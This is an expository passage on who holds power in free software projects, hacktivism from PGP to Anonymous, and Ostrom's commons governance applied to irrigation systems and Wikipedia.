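Because a fork takes so much effort, it matters who runs the original project, and often this is the founder. Linus Torvalds wrote the first version of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, as a student in 1991, and he still makes the final decision on what goes into it. Programmers half-jokingly call such a leader a "benevolent dictator for life".

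In *Governable Spaces* (2024), the media scholar Nathan Schneider treats this as one case of "implicit feudalism", his term for the tendency of online tools to give all power to whoever started a group. He compares such groups with his mother's garden club, which has eight pages of bylaws and had elected her president. He found that the software for his own online groups gave members no way to hold an election or remove an administrator.

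His argument about free software depends on the tools developers use. Torvalds built Git in 2005 to track changes to Linux. Every developer who uses Git has a complete copy of the project, and nothing in Git makes one copy official. Somebody still has to choose which version to release. Most projects never agreed on rules for this because their members saw such rules as a distraction from writing code, so in practice the decision fell to the founder. GitHub, the commercial site where most projects now keep their code, makes this arrangement standard by making whoever creates a project its owner. Other people can complain in the project's discussion threads or copy the code to start a separate version, called a fork, but they have no vote that binds the owner.

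Some projects are run differently. The developers of Debian, an operating system based on Linux, elect their leader under a written constitution. Members of the Apache Software Foundation, which looks after many programs, elect its board, and the foundation forbids its projects to have dictators. In 2005, Tang tried looser rules with Pugs, an experimental version of the programming language Perl 6. Anyone who sent in a single correction could then change the main copy directly, and within a year there were about 200 active contributors. Tang thinks this was safe only because a mistake in Pugs could do little harm and everyone could see and undo it.

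Schneider admits that founder rule can suit a project's early years, and he does not try to show that elected projects write better software. Linux is strong evidence that founder rule can produce very good software. His argument is stronger on how leaders treat people. Torvalds was notoriously rude to contributors for years before he took a break in 2018 to work on his behaviour. Many projects adopted codes of conduct only after developers such as Coraline Ada Ehmke pressed them to and cases of sexual harassment accumulated, and even these codes depend on the owner's willingness to enforce them. The right to fork did little for people who were mistreated, since someone driven out of a project seldom has the helpers to start a rival one.

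Employers also have a lot of influence, because they pay for most of the work on the biggest projects. The Linux Foundation's 2017 report on kernel development attributed only about 8 per cent of the changes to developers known to be unpaid. Torvalds can reject changes from a company's engineers, but he can't make the company pay for other work. The foundation is a non-profit that companies fund, and in 2016 it removed its individual members' right to elect directors.

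### Too few maintainers

Popular programs often depend on very few people. *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (Avelino, Passos and colleagues, 2016) estimated how many developers would have to leave a project before it was in serious trouble, based on who had written most of each file. The estimate was one or two developers for 65 per cent of the 133 popular GitHub projects studied. The method is rough, because people who didn't write a file may also understand it. When the researchers asked developers about the estimates for their own projects, only about half of the answers agreed fully or partly.

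Heartbleed, a bug that researchers disclosed in April 2014, showed what this can lead to. It was in OpenSSL, a free program that many websites used to encrypt their traffic. To test whether a connection still worked, one computer could send another a short message, state its length and get the same message back. OpenSSL did not check that the stated length was correct. An attacker could send a single word, claim it was 64 kilobytes long, and receive that word followed by whatever came next in the server's memory, which might include passwords.

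The Heartbleed bug had been in OpenSSL's public code for two years, so the many reviewers Raymond counted on had had plenty of time to find it. But almost nobody had been paid to look. OpenSSL had only one person working on it full time and received about $2,000 a year in donations, according to Steve Marquess, who handled its finances. After Heartbleed, technology companies that relied on OpenSSL pledged millions of dollars through the Linux Foundation for neglected projects. Closed code has had terrible bugs too, so Heartbleed doesn't show that open code is less secure.

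One tired volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained XZ, a set of file-compression tools that many versions of Linux include. Somebody using the name Jia Tan spent about two years sending him useful contributions, while apparently fake accounts pressed him to accept more help. After winning his trust, Jia Tan hid a backdoor in the released files that could have let an attacker run commands on other people's computers. In March 2024, Andres Freund, a developer who did not work on XZ, noticed that remote logins on a test version of Debian were taking about half a second too long. He traced the delay to XZ and reported the backdoor before it reached the main stable versions of Linux.

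Supporters of open source can fairly point out that an outsider was able to investigate and publish what he found. But the discovery took luck, and the attacker had found a way around inspection. The right to study a program protects people only if they study the same code they run. In this case, part of the malicious code was inside what looked like test data, which hardly anyone reads, and the script that activated it was in the packaged release but not in the public source that other developers would normally check.

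### Software that runs on someone else's computer

The GPL's condition applies when somebody passes on a copy of the program. A company that runs a changed version on its own servers and lets people use it over the internet doesn't pass on a copy, so it can build a service on GPL software without showing users the source code.

The Affero GPL closes part of this gap. A company called Affero published the first version in 2002, and the Free Software Foundation, which Stallman had founded to support GNU, issued its own in 2007. Anyone who changes an Affero GPL program and lets people use it over a network must offer those people the source of the changed version. They can then study it and run it on their own server. Some companies avoid the licence because of this requirement, and Google forbids its staff to use software released under it.

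Even the Affero GPL gives users no control over the copy running on someone else's server. Stallman's example is a service that translates a user's text into Spanish. The operator decides how the translation works, can change it at any time, and has her text. Stallman argues that this takes control away from her just as closed software does, even if every program on the server is free. He advises her to run a free program on her own computer instead. This is realistic for translating a letter, but not for a search engine, which needs a huge index of the web and the machines to hold it, neither of which comes with the source code.

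### What users who cannot program gained

Most software users never write any software, so the power they gained most directly from free software was the power to refuse proprietary programs. Anyone can replace Windows with a free operating system without paying, and no company can take that system away, because nobody owns it outright. But refusing a program is difficult when other people use it. Stallman gives the example of Skype, which people had to install if they wanted to talk to a Skype user. StatCounter, which estimates market shares from website visits, put Linux at about 4 per cent of desktop computers in early 2024. Most smartphones run Android, which contains the Linux kernel, but on many of them the owner cannot replace the operating system.

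People who can't program can inspect and change software only through others, which sometimes works very well. After programmers discovered Linux inside a popular Linksys router in 2003, they pressured the company into publishing the router's source code, and volunteers used it to start OpenWrt, a free operating system for routers. The Software Freedom Conservancy notes that owners can now use OpenWrt to block advertisements throughout a home. A parent who does this benefits from freedoms 1 and 3 without reading any code, but she depends on somebody else having wanted the same thing. A school with an unusual need could hire a local programmer to adapt a free program, which it could not do with a closed one. Arnstein made the same point about residents and their planners, and cost is the limit in both cases.

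Users gained almost no power to decide what developers build. Even Debian, one of the most democratic large projects, gives the vote only to its developers, who must pass a demanding admission process. In its Social Contract, Debian promises to be guided by the needs of its users, but they cannot vote on who leads the project or what the contract says.

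## Hacktivism from the encryption disputes to Anonymous, 1991 to 2013

Free software programmers mostly worked within the law and used copyright to protect what they shared. Hacktivists use similar skills in open conflict with a government or company, and some break the law. Some hacktivists build tools that make a government's control of a technology unworkable, while others disrupt an opponent's websites or disclose its secrets. These practices raise different objections, because people can choose whether to use a tool but have no say when protesters block a website they rely on.

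### PGP and the export rules

Early in 1991 the US Senate was considering a bill with a clause urging makers of communications systems to let the government read people's messages. The clause would not have been binding, but Phil Zimmermann, a software consultant in Colorado, thought a ban on private encryption might follow. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Zimmermann rushed to finish a free encryption program for email before any ban, and missed five mortgage payments while writing it, as he recalled in *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary* (2001).

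The program, Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), lets people who have never met write to each other in secret. Each user publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to her, and keeps private a second key, the only one that can decrypt it. On 5 June 1991 Zimmermann sent PGP to two friends, who put it online. At his request, one of them marked his posting "US only". The label was only advisory, though Zimmermann believed it controlled where the posting went, and people abroad soon had the program.

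This mattered because American law classed encryption software as a munition and required a licence to export it. Americans could use any encryption they liked within the country, but companies that sold worldwide often made a single version weak enough to export, so the rules weakened domestic encryption too, as Jarvis and Martin explain in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*. Customs agents questioned Zimmermann in February 1993, according to Reason's *Technology* (1994).

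Zimmermann responded by publishing PGP's source code as a printed book, which readers abroad could scan into a computer. In *Author's preface to the book* (Zimmermann, 1995), he explained that the government would find it politically difficult to ban the export of a book that anyone could find in a public library. The investigation made PGP more popular.

In January 1996 the federal prosecutor closed the case against Zimmermann without giving a reason. Zimmermann's lawyer suggested in *News Release* (Dubois, 1996) that his client might not have broken the law, or that the government might have feared a ruling that the export rules were unconstitutional. He warned that exporting encryption was still illegal.

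### The Clipper chip

While the government was investigating Zimmermann, it tried to make its own encryption the standard. In April 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, which would provide strong encryption for telephone calls and which manufacturers could export freely. In return, the government would hold a copy of every chip's key, an arrangement called key escrow.

*Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) describes how the Clipper chip worked. At the start of a call, each chip sent a block of data containing the key for that call, encrypted with the chip's own key. Two agencies each held half of the chip's key. Police with authority to tap the line could obtain both halves, combine them, decrypt the call's key and listen. To stop people from leaving out the block, the receiving chip did not decrypt anything until it had checked that the block was valid.

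Matt Blaze was a young researcher at AT&T, the only company to make a full product based on the system. The National Security Agency (NSA), which had designed the system, gave him a related device to experiment with and agreed to let him publish the results. He found that the check depended on a number with only 65,536 possible values. A user could have a computer try them until the chip accepted a false block, and then use the government's strong encryption while the police got a key that did not work. The New York Times reported the flaw on its front page in 1994.

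The federal standards agency, NIST (1994), replied that the scheme still met its basic aim of giving people secure communications while allowing lawful wiretaps. This was true for people who used the chip as intended, but the police probably most wanted to listen to people who didn't. Blaze doubts that his paper decided the matter. A database of everyone's keys would have been a tempting target for spies, and the scheme required people to buy special chips just as ordinary software was starting to offer encryption almost for free.

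### Code as speech

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle and described it in a paper and a short program. The State Department told him he needed a munitions licence to publish either, though it later dropped the claim about the paper. He sued in 1995 to challenge the export rules, with the support of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and won in the district court.

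The government appealed, and in May 1999 the Ninth Circuit ruled for Bernstein by two to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*. The majority reasoned that programmers write source code for people to read as well as for machines to run, so it can express scientific ideas. Requiring a licence before publication was therefore a "prior restraint", a kind of censorship that American courts rarely allow. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, and no court could review their decision. The rules also exempted a program printed on paper but restricted the same program on a floppy disk.

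The ruling did not remain law, because the court withdrew it so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government eased the rules before the rehearing. Bernstein kept challenging the remaining rules until 2002, when government lawyers told the district court that they would not enforce several of the provisions, according to *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (Bernstein, 2003). The judge then dismissed the case. *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003) argues that the government had avoided defeat by relaxing its rules whenever a court looked likely to strike them down. Another appeals court did hold, in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), that the First Amendment protects source code. A law professor had brought that case because he wanted to publish encryption programs for his students.

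### What ended the controls

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) put the new policy into effect in January 2000. Companies could export encryption of any strength to private customers almost anywhere, usually after a technical review. Programmers could publish free source code without review if they emailed the government the code's location. The US mostly kept its controls on sales to foreign governments and to seven countries it accused of supporting terrorism.

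In *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary*, Zimmermann (2021) called the outcome "a triumph of activism". The best evidence against him comes from Jarvis and Martin, who interviewed eleven people involved in the dispute, including former officials, lobbyists and activists. Most thought industry had ended key escrow. Microsoft and its allies had argued that foreign customers would refuse products to which the US government held the keys and buy from foreign rivals instead. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the government's encryption committee, said policymakers regarded PGP as "background noise" because they doubted that software no company had developed would succeed commercially. Others recalled that PGP was too hard for most people to use. McConnell also said the briefings sent to the president never mentioned the court cases as relevant to key escrow.

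The people interviewed were recalling events from more than twenty years earlier, and some had reason to exaggerate their own side's influence. Unlike the others, one interviewee, an NSA technical director, thought the court rulings had mattered most. The study is still persuasive about key escrow, but it ends when that policy did, in late 1997, before the appeals court's ruling and more than two years before the export rules changed. Commercial pressure explains well why the government let companies sell strong encryption, but the courts probably had more to do with why officials also stopped reviewing source code that people gave away, which was close to what Bernstein had asked for.

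Activists and companies also needed each other. Stewart Baker, the NSA's chief lawyer in the early 1990s, told Jarvis and Martin that privacy groups were much less formidable without Silicon Valley. Activists supplied experts, technical criticism and several of the lawsuits, while companies supplied money and access to the president.

PGP gave strong encryption to people with the patience to learn it, but most people got it only after companies could build it into ordinary products. Bernstein's cr.yp.to blog (2024) says that in the late 1990s 95 per cent of encrypted web connections still used the weak key length that the export rules permitted. The drawback of relying on companies is that they now decide how private most people's messages are. A keynote published by Signal, the organisation behind the encrypted messaging app, criticises the campaigners of the 1990s for being content to leave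 such choices to a handful of firms.

The government's fears about crime are harder to assess. Blaze reports that in 2010 police encountered encryption in only six of 3,194 wiretaps, and it never stopped them from getting the evidence. But that was before the most popular messaging apps encrypted everything by default, and Baker says criminals have since made serious use of encryption.

### Virtual sit-ins and Operation Payback

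Other activists aimed to block websites temporarily. The Electronic Disturbance Theater, a group of four artists and activists in the United States, organised "virtual sit-ins" in 1998 to support the Zapatistas, an indigenous movement in southern Mexico. The group announced a time and a target, and supporters opened a web page that made their browsers repeatedly request the target's pages. Some requests were for nonexistent pages, so that the Mexican president's server would log that "human rights" had not been found.

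The group counted more than 8,000 participants in its first action in April, which slowed the president's website and blocked it at times. When the group targeted the Pentagon's website in September, the Pentagon responded with a program that crashed the protesters' browsers. The actions caused little lasting disruption, but they brought press coverage to a distant conflict. No prosecutor charged the organisers.

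Operation Payback was larger and led to many prosecutions. Anonymous, which ran it, was a shifting collection of people who started out organising pranks on the message board 4chan and took up political protest in 2008, against the Church of Scientology. The operation began in September 2010 with attacks on film and music industry groups that opposed file-sharing. In December, PayPal, Mastercard and Visa stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks, which was publishing secret American diplomatic cables, and Anonymous attacked them in response. The attacks made the main Mastercard and Visa websites unreachable for hours, but people could still pay with their cards, and WikiLeaks did not get its payment services back.

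Thousands of volunteers took part, but they did not supply most of the traffic. Gabriella Coleman, an anthropologist who spent years in Anonymous's chat rooms, reports in *Hacker, Hoaxer, Whistleblower, Spy* (2014) that the attacks relied heavily on botnets, which are networks of computers that someone has taken over without their owners' knowledge. This weakens the comparison with a sit-in, where everyone present chose to be there.

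American prosecutors charged fourteen people over the attack on PayPal, and thirteen of them pleaded guilty in December 2013. Most admitted a felony, which the court could later dismiss if they stayed out of trouble. In Britain, a judge sentenced Christopher Weatherhead, a student who had helped organise the campaign, to 18 months in prison. The court heard that the attacks had cost PayPal £3.5 million.

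### The Hacktivismo Declaration

Some hackers objected to these methods on principle. The Cult of the Dead Cow, an American hacker group that claims to have coined the word "hacktivism", set up an offshoot called Hacktivismo to help people get around internet censorship. The Hacktivismo Declaration of July 2001 is based on the right to seek and receive information in Article 19 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In it, the group condemned governments that block their citizens' access to the internet and promised to write software that defeats the blocks. It accepted that governments may restrict some material, including child pornography and properly classified state secrets.

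Oxblood Ruffin, who led Hacktivismo, thought it inconsistent to defend free expression by silencing a website. He compared such attacks to shouting down an opponent at a public meeting. The Electrohippies, a British group that organised a virtual sit-in against the World Trade Organization in 1999, replied that their method worked only if very many people agreed with the cause, which gave it a kind of democratic backing. Ruffin's objection seems stronger when the target is a small newspaper's website than when it is the website of a president, who can call a press conference. The Electrohippies' reply fails once a few people with botnets can have the same effect as a crowd.

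In 2002 Hacktivismo also tried to control what people did with its own tools. Its software licence let anyone read and change the code, but forbade them to use it to violate human rights or to add features that spy on users. The Free Software Foundation ruled that this was not a free software licence, because it limited what people could use a program for. The licence was also hard to enforce, since secret police who are willing to torture people are unlikely to obey a licence. Hacktivismo tried to deal with this by requiring governments that used the software to accept being sued, but few programmers outside the group adopted the licence.

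### Disclosure and the Snowden case

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor at the NSA, gave journalists a large collection of its secret documents, some of which concerned encryption. Jarvis and Martin describe an NSA programme that placed hidden weaknesses in commercial encryption products, and suggest that the agency may have put more effort into covert access because it had lost the public argument in the 1990s.

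The clearest legal consequence of Snowden's leak concerned telephone records. The first document journalists published was a secret court order requiring Verizon to give the NSA records of all its customers' calls, but not their content. In February 2013 the Supreme Court had dismissed a challenge to a different surveillance programme because the people suing could not prove that the government was watching them. After the leak, the American Civil Liberties Union could prove that its own records were being collected, because it was a Verizon customer. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised the collection, and in June Congress passed a law that ended it. The leak let the public inspect the programme, while decisions about its future remained with courts and legislators.

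An official privacy board found no case in which the telephone records programme had made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation. But Snowden took far more than the documents about that programme. A House of Representatives committee reported in 2016 that most of the files had nothing to do with Americans' privacy and that many concerned military matters. Snowden alone decided what to take, and he and a few journalists decided what the public needed to know. The government charged him under the Espionage Act, and he has lived in Russia since 2013.

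### Is hacktivism civil disobedience?

Hacktivists often compare themselves to the civil rights protesters who sat at segregated lunch counters. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls defined civil disobedience as a public, non-violent and conscientious breach of the law that aims to change laws or policies. Those who commit it accept the legal consequences, which shows that they respect the law in general. Many people also think the harm a protest causes should be in proportion to the wrong it opposes.

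The Electronic Disturbance Theater fits the definition fairly easily, since its members used their own names, announced their actions and did little damage. Zimmermann is a less clear case. He put his name on PGP, but during the investigation he hid his wish for it to spread worldwide, because saying so would have helped the prosecutor prove intent. Bernstein does not fit the definition, because he asked for permission and then went to court. Snowden named himself within days, but only after leaving the country. He has argued that a trial would be unfair because the Espionage Act would not let him tell a jury why he acted.

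Most members of Anonymous concealed their names and hoped to avoid arrest. Coleman argues that anonymity was partly a principle, because members disapproved of anyone who used the group to become famous. That may explain their masks, but it does not show that they respected the law. Some volunteers also did not know they were risking punishment. Those in Operation Payback received instructions stating that they were very unlikely to be caught, although the software did nothing to hide them.

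Molly Sauter argues in *The Coming Swarm* (2014) that the usual criteria are too strict for online protesters. People who block an office lobby usually face a minor charge such as trespass, while a few minutes spent helping to block a website can be a felony under American computer law. Online protesters also have no public pavement from which to picket a company, since almost every site is private property. Sauter does not excuse botnets, because they use other people's computers without permission. Pierre Omidyar, the chairman of eBay, which then owned PayPal, made a similar point in 2013, that each defendant should answer only for the damage one person had done and that misdemeanour charges would have been enough.

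Sauter's argument about punishment is convincing for volunteers who used their own computers, and it is a good reason to reduce the penalties. But it does not settle who may decide that a company deserves an attack. Anonymous sometimes held online polls about targets, but Coleman describes a private channel in which a few people made many of the decisions. The companies' customers and employees had no vote and could not remove the people who chose the targets.

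The lack of accountability did more harm when Anonymous accused individuals. In October 2012, after Amanda Todd, a Canadian teenager who had been blackmailed online, killed herself, people acting as Anonymous published the name and address of a man in British Columbia and accused him of tormenting her. The police said the accusation was unfounded, and a Canadian court later convicted a Dutch man. If a newspaper had made the same mistake, the man could have complained to its editor or sued its publisher.

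## Commons governance from fisheries to Wikipedia, 1968 to 2014

People who govern a commons begin by agreeing who belongs, what each member may take and who will check, whereas Anonymous had no fixed membership and no rules about who could speak for it. Farmers around Valencia in Spain have shared irrigation canals under written rules since at least 1435, and the volunteers who write Wikipedia work in a roughly similar way. Many scholars used to think such arrangements were bound to fail, largely because of an essay the American ecologist Garrett Hardin published in 1968.

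### Hardin's pasture

Hardin's "The Tragedy of the Commons" was mainly about population growth, but most people remember it for a few paragraphs about a pasture open to everyone. Suppose ten herders share a pasture that already feeds as many cattle as it can. One herder adds an animal, which is worth 10 to him. The extra grazing does damage worth 20, which falls equally on all ten, so he loses 2 and has a net gain of 8. The other nine lose 2 each, and the group is 10 worse off.

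Ten herders share a pasture, and each must decide whether to add an animal. Each added animal earns its owner 10 but does 20 in damage, which all ten herders share equally. Adding one therefore leaves a herder 8 better off than holding back, whatever the others do. If all ten add an animal, they ruin the pasture and each loses 10 overall, but a herder who held back while the other nine went ahead would lose 18.

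Many of Hardin's readers concluded that only private ownership or government control could save a shared resource. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom replied that he had described a resource without rules, which scholars call open access, and that most real commons have rules. In 1998 Hardin accepted that he should have written about an "unmanaged" commons.

Suppose the herders agree not to add animals and to fine anyone who does. If they detect one breach in five, a cheat pays, on average, a fifth of the fine per breach, so any fine above 40 outweighs the gain of 8.

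That calculation applies equally to a village committee and a distant ministry, but the ministry is likely to make more mistakes. If its inspectors also fine one honest herder in twenty, obeying becomes less attractive, and the fine must exceed about 53 to make it worthwhile. Ostrom worked through a similar example with two herders and a fixed fine. In it, an agency that judged each herder correctly 70 per cent of the time failed to stop overgrazing, and its fines left both herders worse off than if it had not existed.

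Private ownership has its own problems. If the herders divide the pasture and rain falls on only one half that year, one herder's cattle starve while the other has spare grass. Ostrom suggested that the herders could instead write their own contract and pay somebody to enforce it. They know the pasture and see each other every day, and either can refuse a bad agreement. She presented this as one solution among many, and criticised both camps for insisting that theirs was the only one.

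Hardin's herders also never talk to each other. *Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom's 2009 Nobel lecture, describes experiments in which people sharing a resource could talk before deciding how much to take. Talking reduced overuse, although simple game theory predicts that unenforceable promises make no difference.

### Eight principles and one irrigation system

Ostrom and her colleagues collected case studies of shared fisheries, forests, pastures and canals, and closely examined those that users had long governed themselves. The rules differed too much for any one set to explain why these systems had lasted, but the systems shared eight broader features, which Ostrom called design principles. She described them as speculative and did not claim that all eight were necessary.

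Valencia illustrates all of them. The area gets little rain, the flow of the River Turia varies greatly from year to year, and more than 80 per cent of the farms are smaller than a hectare. In 1435, 84 farmers from two of the canals met in a monastery to approve written rules, some of which were probably older than the Christian conquest of the city in 1238.

| Principle | What it means | How it works in Valencia |
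|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear boundaries | People know what the resource is and who may use it | The right to water belongs to particular plots of land |
| 2. Rules that fit local conditions | Limits on use suit the place, and those who benefit more contribute more | Farmers normally take water in turn, but in a severe drought the neediest crops come first |
| 3. Collective choice | Most people affected by the rules can help to change them | Landowners on each canal elect its chief officer, the syndic, who must farm there himself |
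| 4. Monitoring | The people who check on users are users themselves or answer to them | Guards patrol the canals, and farmers waiting for water watch both the guards and each other |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | Penalties start small and rise with the seriousness of the offence | The canal's own rules set the fines |
| 6. Conflict resolution | Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | A water court meets on Thursdays outside the cathedral and decides cases on the spot, without lawyers |
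| 7. Right to organise | The government does not challenge the users' right to make rules | Spanish law recognises the water court |
| 8. Nested layers | Larger systems divide the work between several levels | Each canal runs itself, and the syndics of seven canals decide together when to apply the rules for low water |

Monitoring takes little effort under the turn system. When a farmer's turn comes, he may take as much water as he needs, provided he doesn't waste it, but if he isn't ready he must wait for the next round. So he works near the canal as his turn approaches, where he can see whether the farmer ahead of him is cheating.

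Fines in Valencia could vary with the offence. The best evidence on how people enforced such rules comes from Castellón, a similar system further up the coast, where books of fines survive from the fifteenth century. Officials recorded 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. About 1,000 households each had perhaps 25 chances a year to steal water, and the books record about 200 thefts, less than one for every hundred chances. Even if the guards missed three thefts out of four, the farmers would still have kept the rules about 97 per cent of the time.

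Most of these fines were only a few pennies. By the herders' reasoning they should have failed, since stealing water in a dry week could save a crop. Ostrom explained the high compliance using the political scientist Margaret Levi's idea of "quasi-voluntary" compliance. People are willing to follow a rule if they believe others are following it too, and they resent being the only ones who do. A guard who catches a thief therefore also reassures everyone else that cheats get caught. A small fine is enough for a neighbour who gave in to temptation once, and a heavy one might turn him against the system. Someone who keeps stealing needs a stronger response.

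A case from the Japanese village of Hirano shows why it helps to handle rule-breaking with some tact. A guard found thirty people, including the heads of leading families, cutting poles on common land before the permitted date. They needed the poles to support their vegetables and thought the village headman had set the date too late. The village fined them, but asked for a donation to the school instead of the usual sake. They broke the rule partly because they disagreed with the headman, and the village seems to have understood that.

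Some self-governing commons excluded some of their users from decisions. In Alicante, another Spanish system that Ostrom studied, a farmer needed 1.8 hectares to vote in the general assembly, although 63 per cent of the farms were smaller than one hectare. In some Japanese villages, only certain households had political rights. A commons can last for centuries while many of the people who work on it have no vote, so its survival is not good evidence that it is democratic.

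### What later studies found

Ostrom had drawn her principles mostly from systems that survived, so the same principles might also have been common among systems that collapsed. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, checked this by reviewing 91 later studies. They took 77 cases from the detailed studies and recorded, where possible, whether each principle was present and whether the community had managed its resource successfully. Their figures for six of the features follow.

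| Feature | Successes where it was present | Successes where it was absent |
|---|---|---|
| Clear group of users | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| Most users can help to change the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| Graduated sanctions | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| Government does not challenge self-rule | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| Nested layers | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

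The result for monitors is striking, although only ten cases lacked accountable monitors. In Nepal, for example, villagers at Jylachitti paid and supervised their own forest guards, who controlled logging better than the guards whom local authorities paid at Dhulikhel. The result for collective choice matters most for citizen control because it suggests that people who can change the rules also tend to look after the resource better.

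Causation is harder to establish. One statistical study of 95 Indian forests found that those with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired guards when a forest was already in poor condition. Collective choice could instead be associated with good condition, because people may attend meetings more willingly when there is still something worth managing. Many of the 77 cases also lacked information on several of the principles. The reviewers worked at Ostrom's university and she commented on their paper, but they reduced the risk of bias by following each original author's judgement where it differed from their own.

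Critics found exceptions too. Herders in the dry Sahel region of Africa often negotiate access to each other's land as the rains move, so a fixed boundary would harm them. People in one district of Zimbabwe preferred to spend their time reaching agreement and rarely used penalties. Cox and colleagues concluded that the principles make success more likely but don't guarantee it, which fits the evidence well. They also discussed the worry that officials might treat the list as a blueprint. A government that imposed it uniformly could break the second principle, that rules should fit local conditions.

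### Knowledge as a commons

In 2007 Ostrom and Charlotte Hess, who ran a digital library on the commons, argued that Ostrom's theory applies to shared knowledge because the work and equipment behind it are limited, even though reading an encyclopaedia article, unlike catching a fish, leaves it there for others. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) summarises their reasoning and extends it to the resources used to build AI. Copying a dataset does not use it up, but somebody has to store it, correct it and record where it came from, and time spent on one of those jobs is not available for another.

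The main danger is therefore neglect. Reading Wikipedia does it no harm, but its articles become useless if too few volunteers remove vandalism. OpenSSL suffered from similar neglect before Heartbleed. Somebody may also use copyright or technical barriers to fence off knowledge that people used to share, a danger that Hardin's pasture did not face. The legal scholar James Boyle called such restrictions a second enclosure movement, after the fencing of common land in England.

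Wikipedia's rules resemble Ostrom's principles in several ways. Anyone may read the site, so the important boundaries concern who may edit. Volunteers watch a list of recent changes and can undo damage with a click. They usually warn vandals before blocking them, and an elected committee decides the most serious disputes between editors. Volunteers write most of these rules themselves, though the Wikimedia Foundation, a non-profit, owns the servers and the name.

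### Why volunteers can build an encyclopaedia

Rules explain how people maintain an existing commons, but the legal scholar Yochai Benkler wanted to know how thousands of strangers could produce one without a boss or wages. In a 2002 article, he called this "commons-based peer production" and identified three conditions for it.

The work must divide into parts that people can do separately. The parts should vary in size, and some must be small, so that someone with five minutes can help and so can someone with a free month. It must also be easy to combine the parts and remove bad ones. Wikipedia meets all these conditions. A retired engineer can write a long article on bridges while a student corrects one date in it, and the software adds each change immediately and keeps the old version in case someone needs to restore it. A novel would be much harder to write this way, because every chapter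 depends on the others and someone has to make them fit.

Projects that meet Benkler's conditions are suited to volunteers, but most of them still fail. Charles Schweik and Robert English studied this in *Internet Success* (2012), using a survey of developers and records from SourceForge, then the largest site for open-source projects. They counted a project as successful if it kept producing useful releases, and as abandoned early if it stopped before releasing any software, as many did.

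The software projects that survived their early stage tended to have leaders who put in many hours and set clear goals. Leaders may also work harder on a project because it is going well, so this link does not prove that effort caused the success. Later on, attracting users and at least a few more developers helped. Most projects were tiny and had hardly any formal rules, which is reasonable when two people can settle everything by email. Abandoned code is also less of a loss than an abandoned canal, because anyone can pick it up years later.

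### How early leaders keep control of wikis

If projects need a committed leader to get started, that leader may never give up power. The German-born sociologist Robert Michels claimed in 1911 that even democratic organisations come under the control of a few people as they grow. He called this the iron law of oligarchy, and his main example was the German Social Democratic Party, which was supposed to be fighting for equality.

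Aaron Shaw and Benjamin Mako Hill tested Michels's idea in *Laboratories of Oligarchy?* (2014), using the complete editing records of 683 wikis, websites that their readers can edit, on the commercial host Wikia. Each wiki had administrators with powers such as blocking users and deleting pages. As a wiki grew, it became less likely to appoint new administrators, and the existing ones used their position more to control what others contributed. Shaw and Hill concluded that Michels was right about these wikis.

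This is strong evidence against the belief that open editing alone keeps a community democratic. However, most of the wikis covered subjects such as games and television series, and their members may not have cared much who the administrators were. The early leaders may also have known the subject best. The study measured who held power and how they used it, and did not show that the articles got worse.

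Something similar happened on English Wikipedia, although it is much larger and lets its editors discuss and vote on each candidate for administrator. It appointed about 400 new administrators in 2007 and fewer than 30 in 2012. Experienced editors had come to expect so much of candidates that few people wanted to apply. Their rising standards were enough to cause the decline, even without a founder trying to hold on to power.

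Members of a wiki can copy its articles and leave, as programmers can with free software. In 2002 many volunteers on the Spanish Wikipedia did so after hearing that the site might carry advertising, and they started a rival encyclopaedia at the University of Seville. The Spanish Wikipedia took a long time to recover, but the rival eventually faded while Wikipedia kept its name and its readers. Even so, the walkout is probably one reason Wikipedia has never carried advertisements.

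### Where commons governance stops working

The communities in Ostrom's book were fairly small, with at most about 15,000 people depending heavily on the resource. Members could see the canal and often knew whose turn it was. Cox and colleagues could not say whether the principles work on a much larger scale, because they reviewed only community-run systems. They thought some principles, such as fair sharing of costs and cheap ways to settle disputes, might carry over. Wikipedia shows that a commons can have a huge number of users, but it is a poor guide to sharing something scarce among millions of strangers, because one person reading it leaves no less for anyone else.

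Contact with large markets can weaken even a small commons. In Papua New Guinea, fishing communities close to markets had probably overfished the most valuable species. Villagers who can sell to a city or find work there depend less on their neighbours' good opinion and on the fishery lasting another twenty years.

A well-run commons may also harm people outside it. Ostrom's book excluded cases in which users could seriously harm outsiders, such as a factory polluting a town downstream. The principles give a voice to people who use the resource, but may give none to those who are only harmed by its use. In 2005 John Seigenthaler, a retired American newspaper editor, discovered that his Wikipedia biography had for months falsely linked him to the assassinations of John and Robert Kennedy. American law protected the site from a libel suit. Wikipedia tightened its rules on who could create articles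 after he described the case in *USA Today*, but most people it might defame could not publish in a national newspaper.

Self-rule also depends on a government that allows it. At Dhulikhel in Nepal, the municipality banned villagers from taking anything from the forest, even the fallen twigs and leaves they had always collected. People ignored the ban, and the forest came under heavy pressure. National officials had more say over irrigation in Alicante than in Valencia, partly because Alicante's farmers relied on a large dam, which is easier to seize than a network of small canals. When Turkey blocked Wikipedia in 2017, the site's editors could do nothing about it, and readers there waited almost three years for the constitutional court to end the ban.

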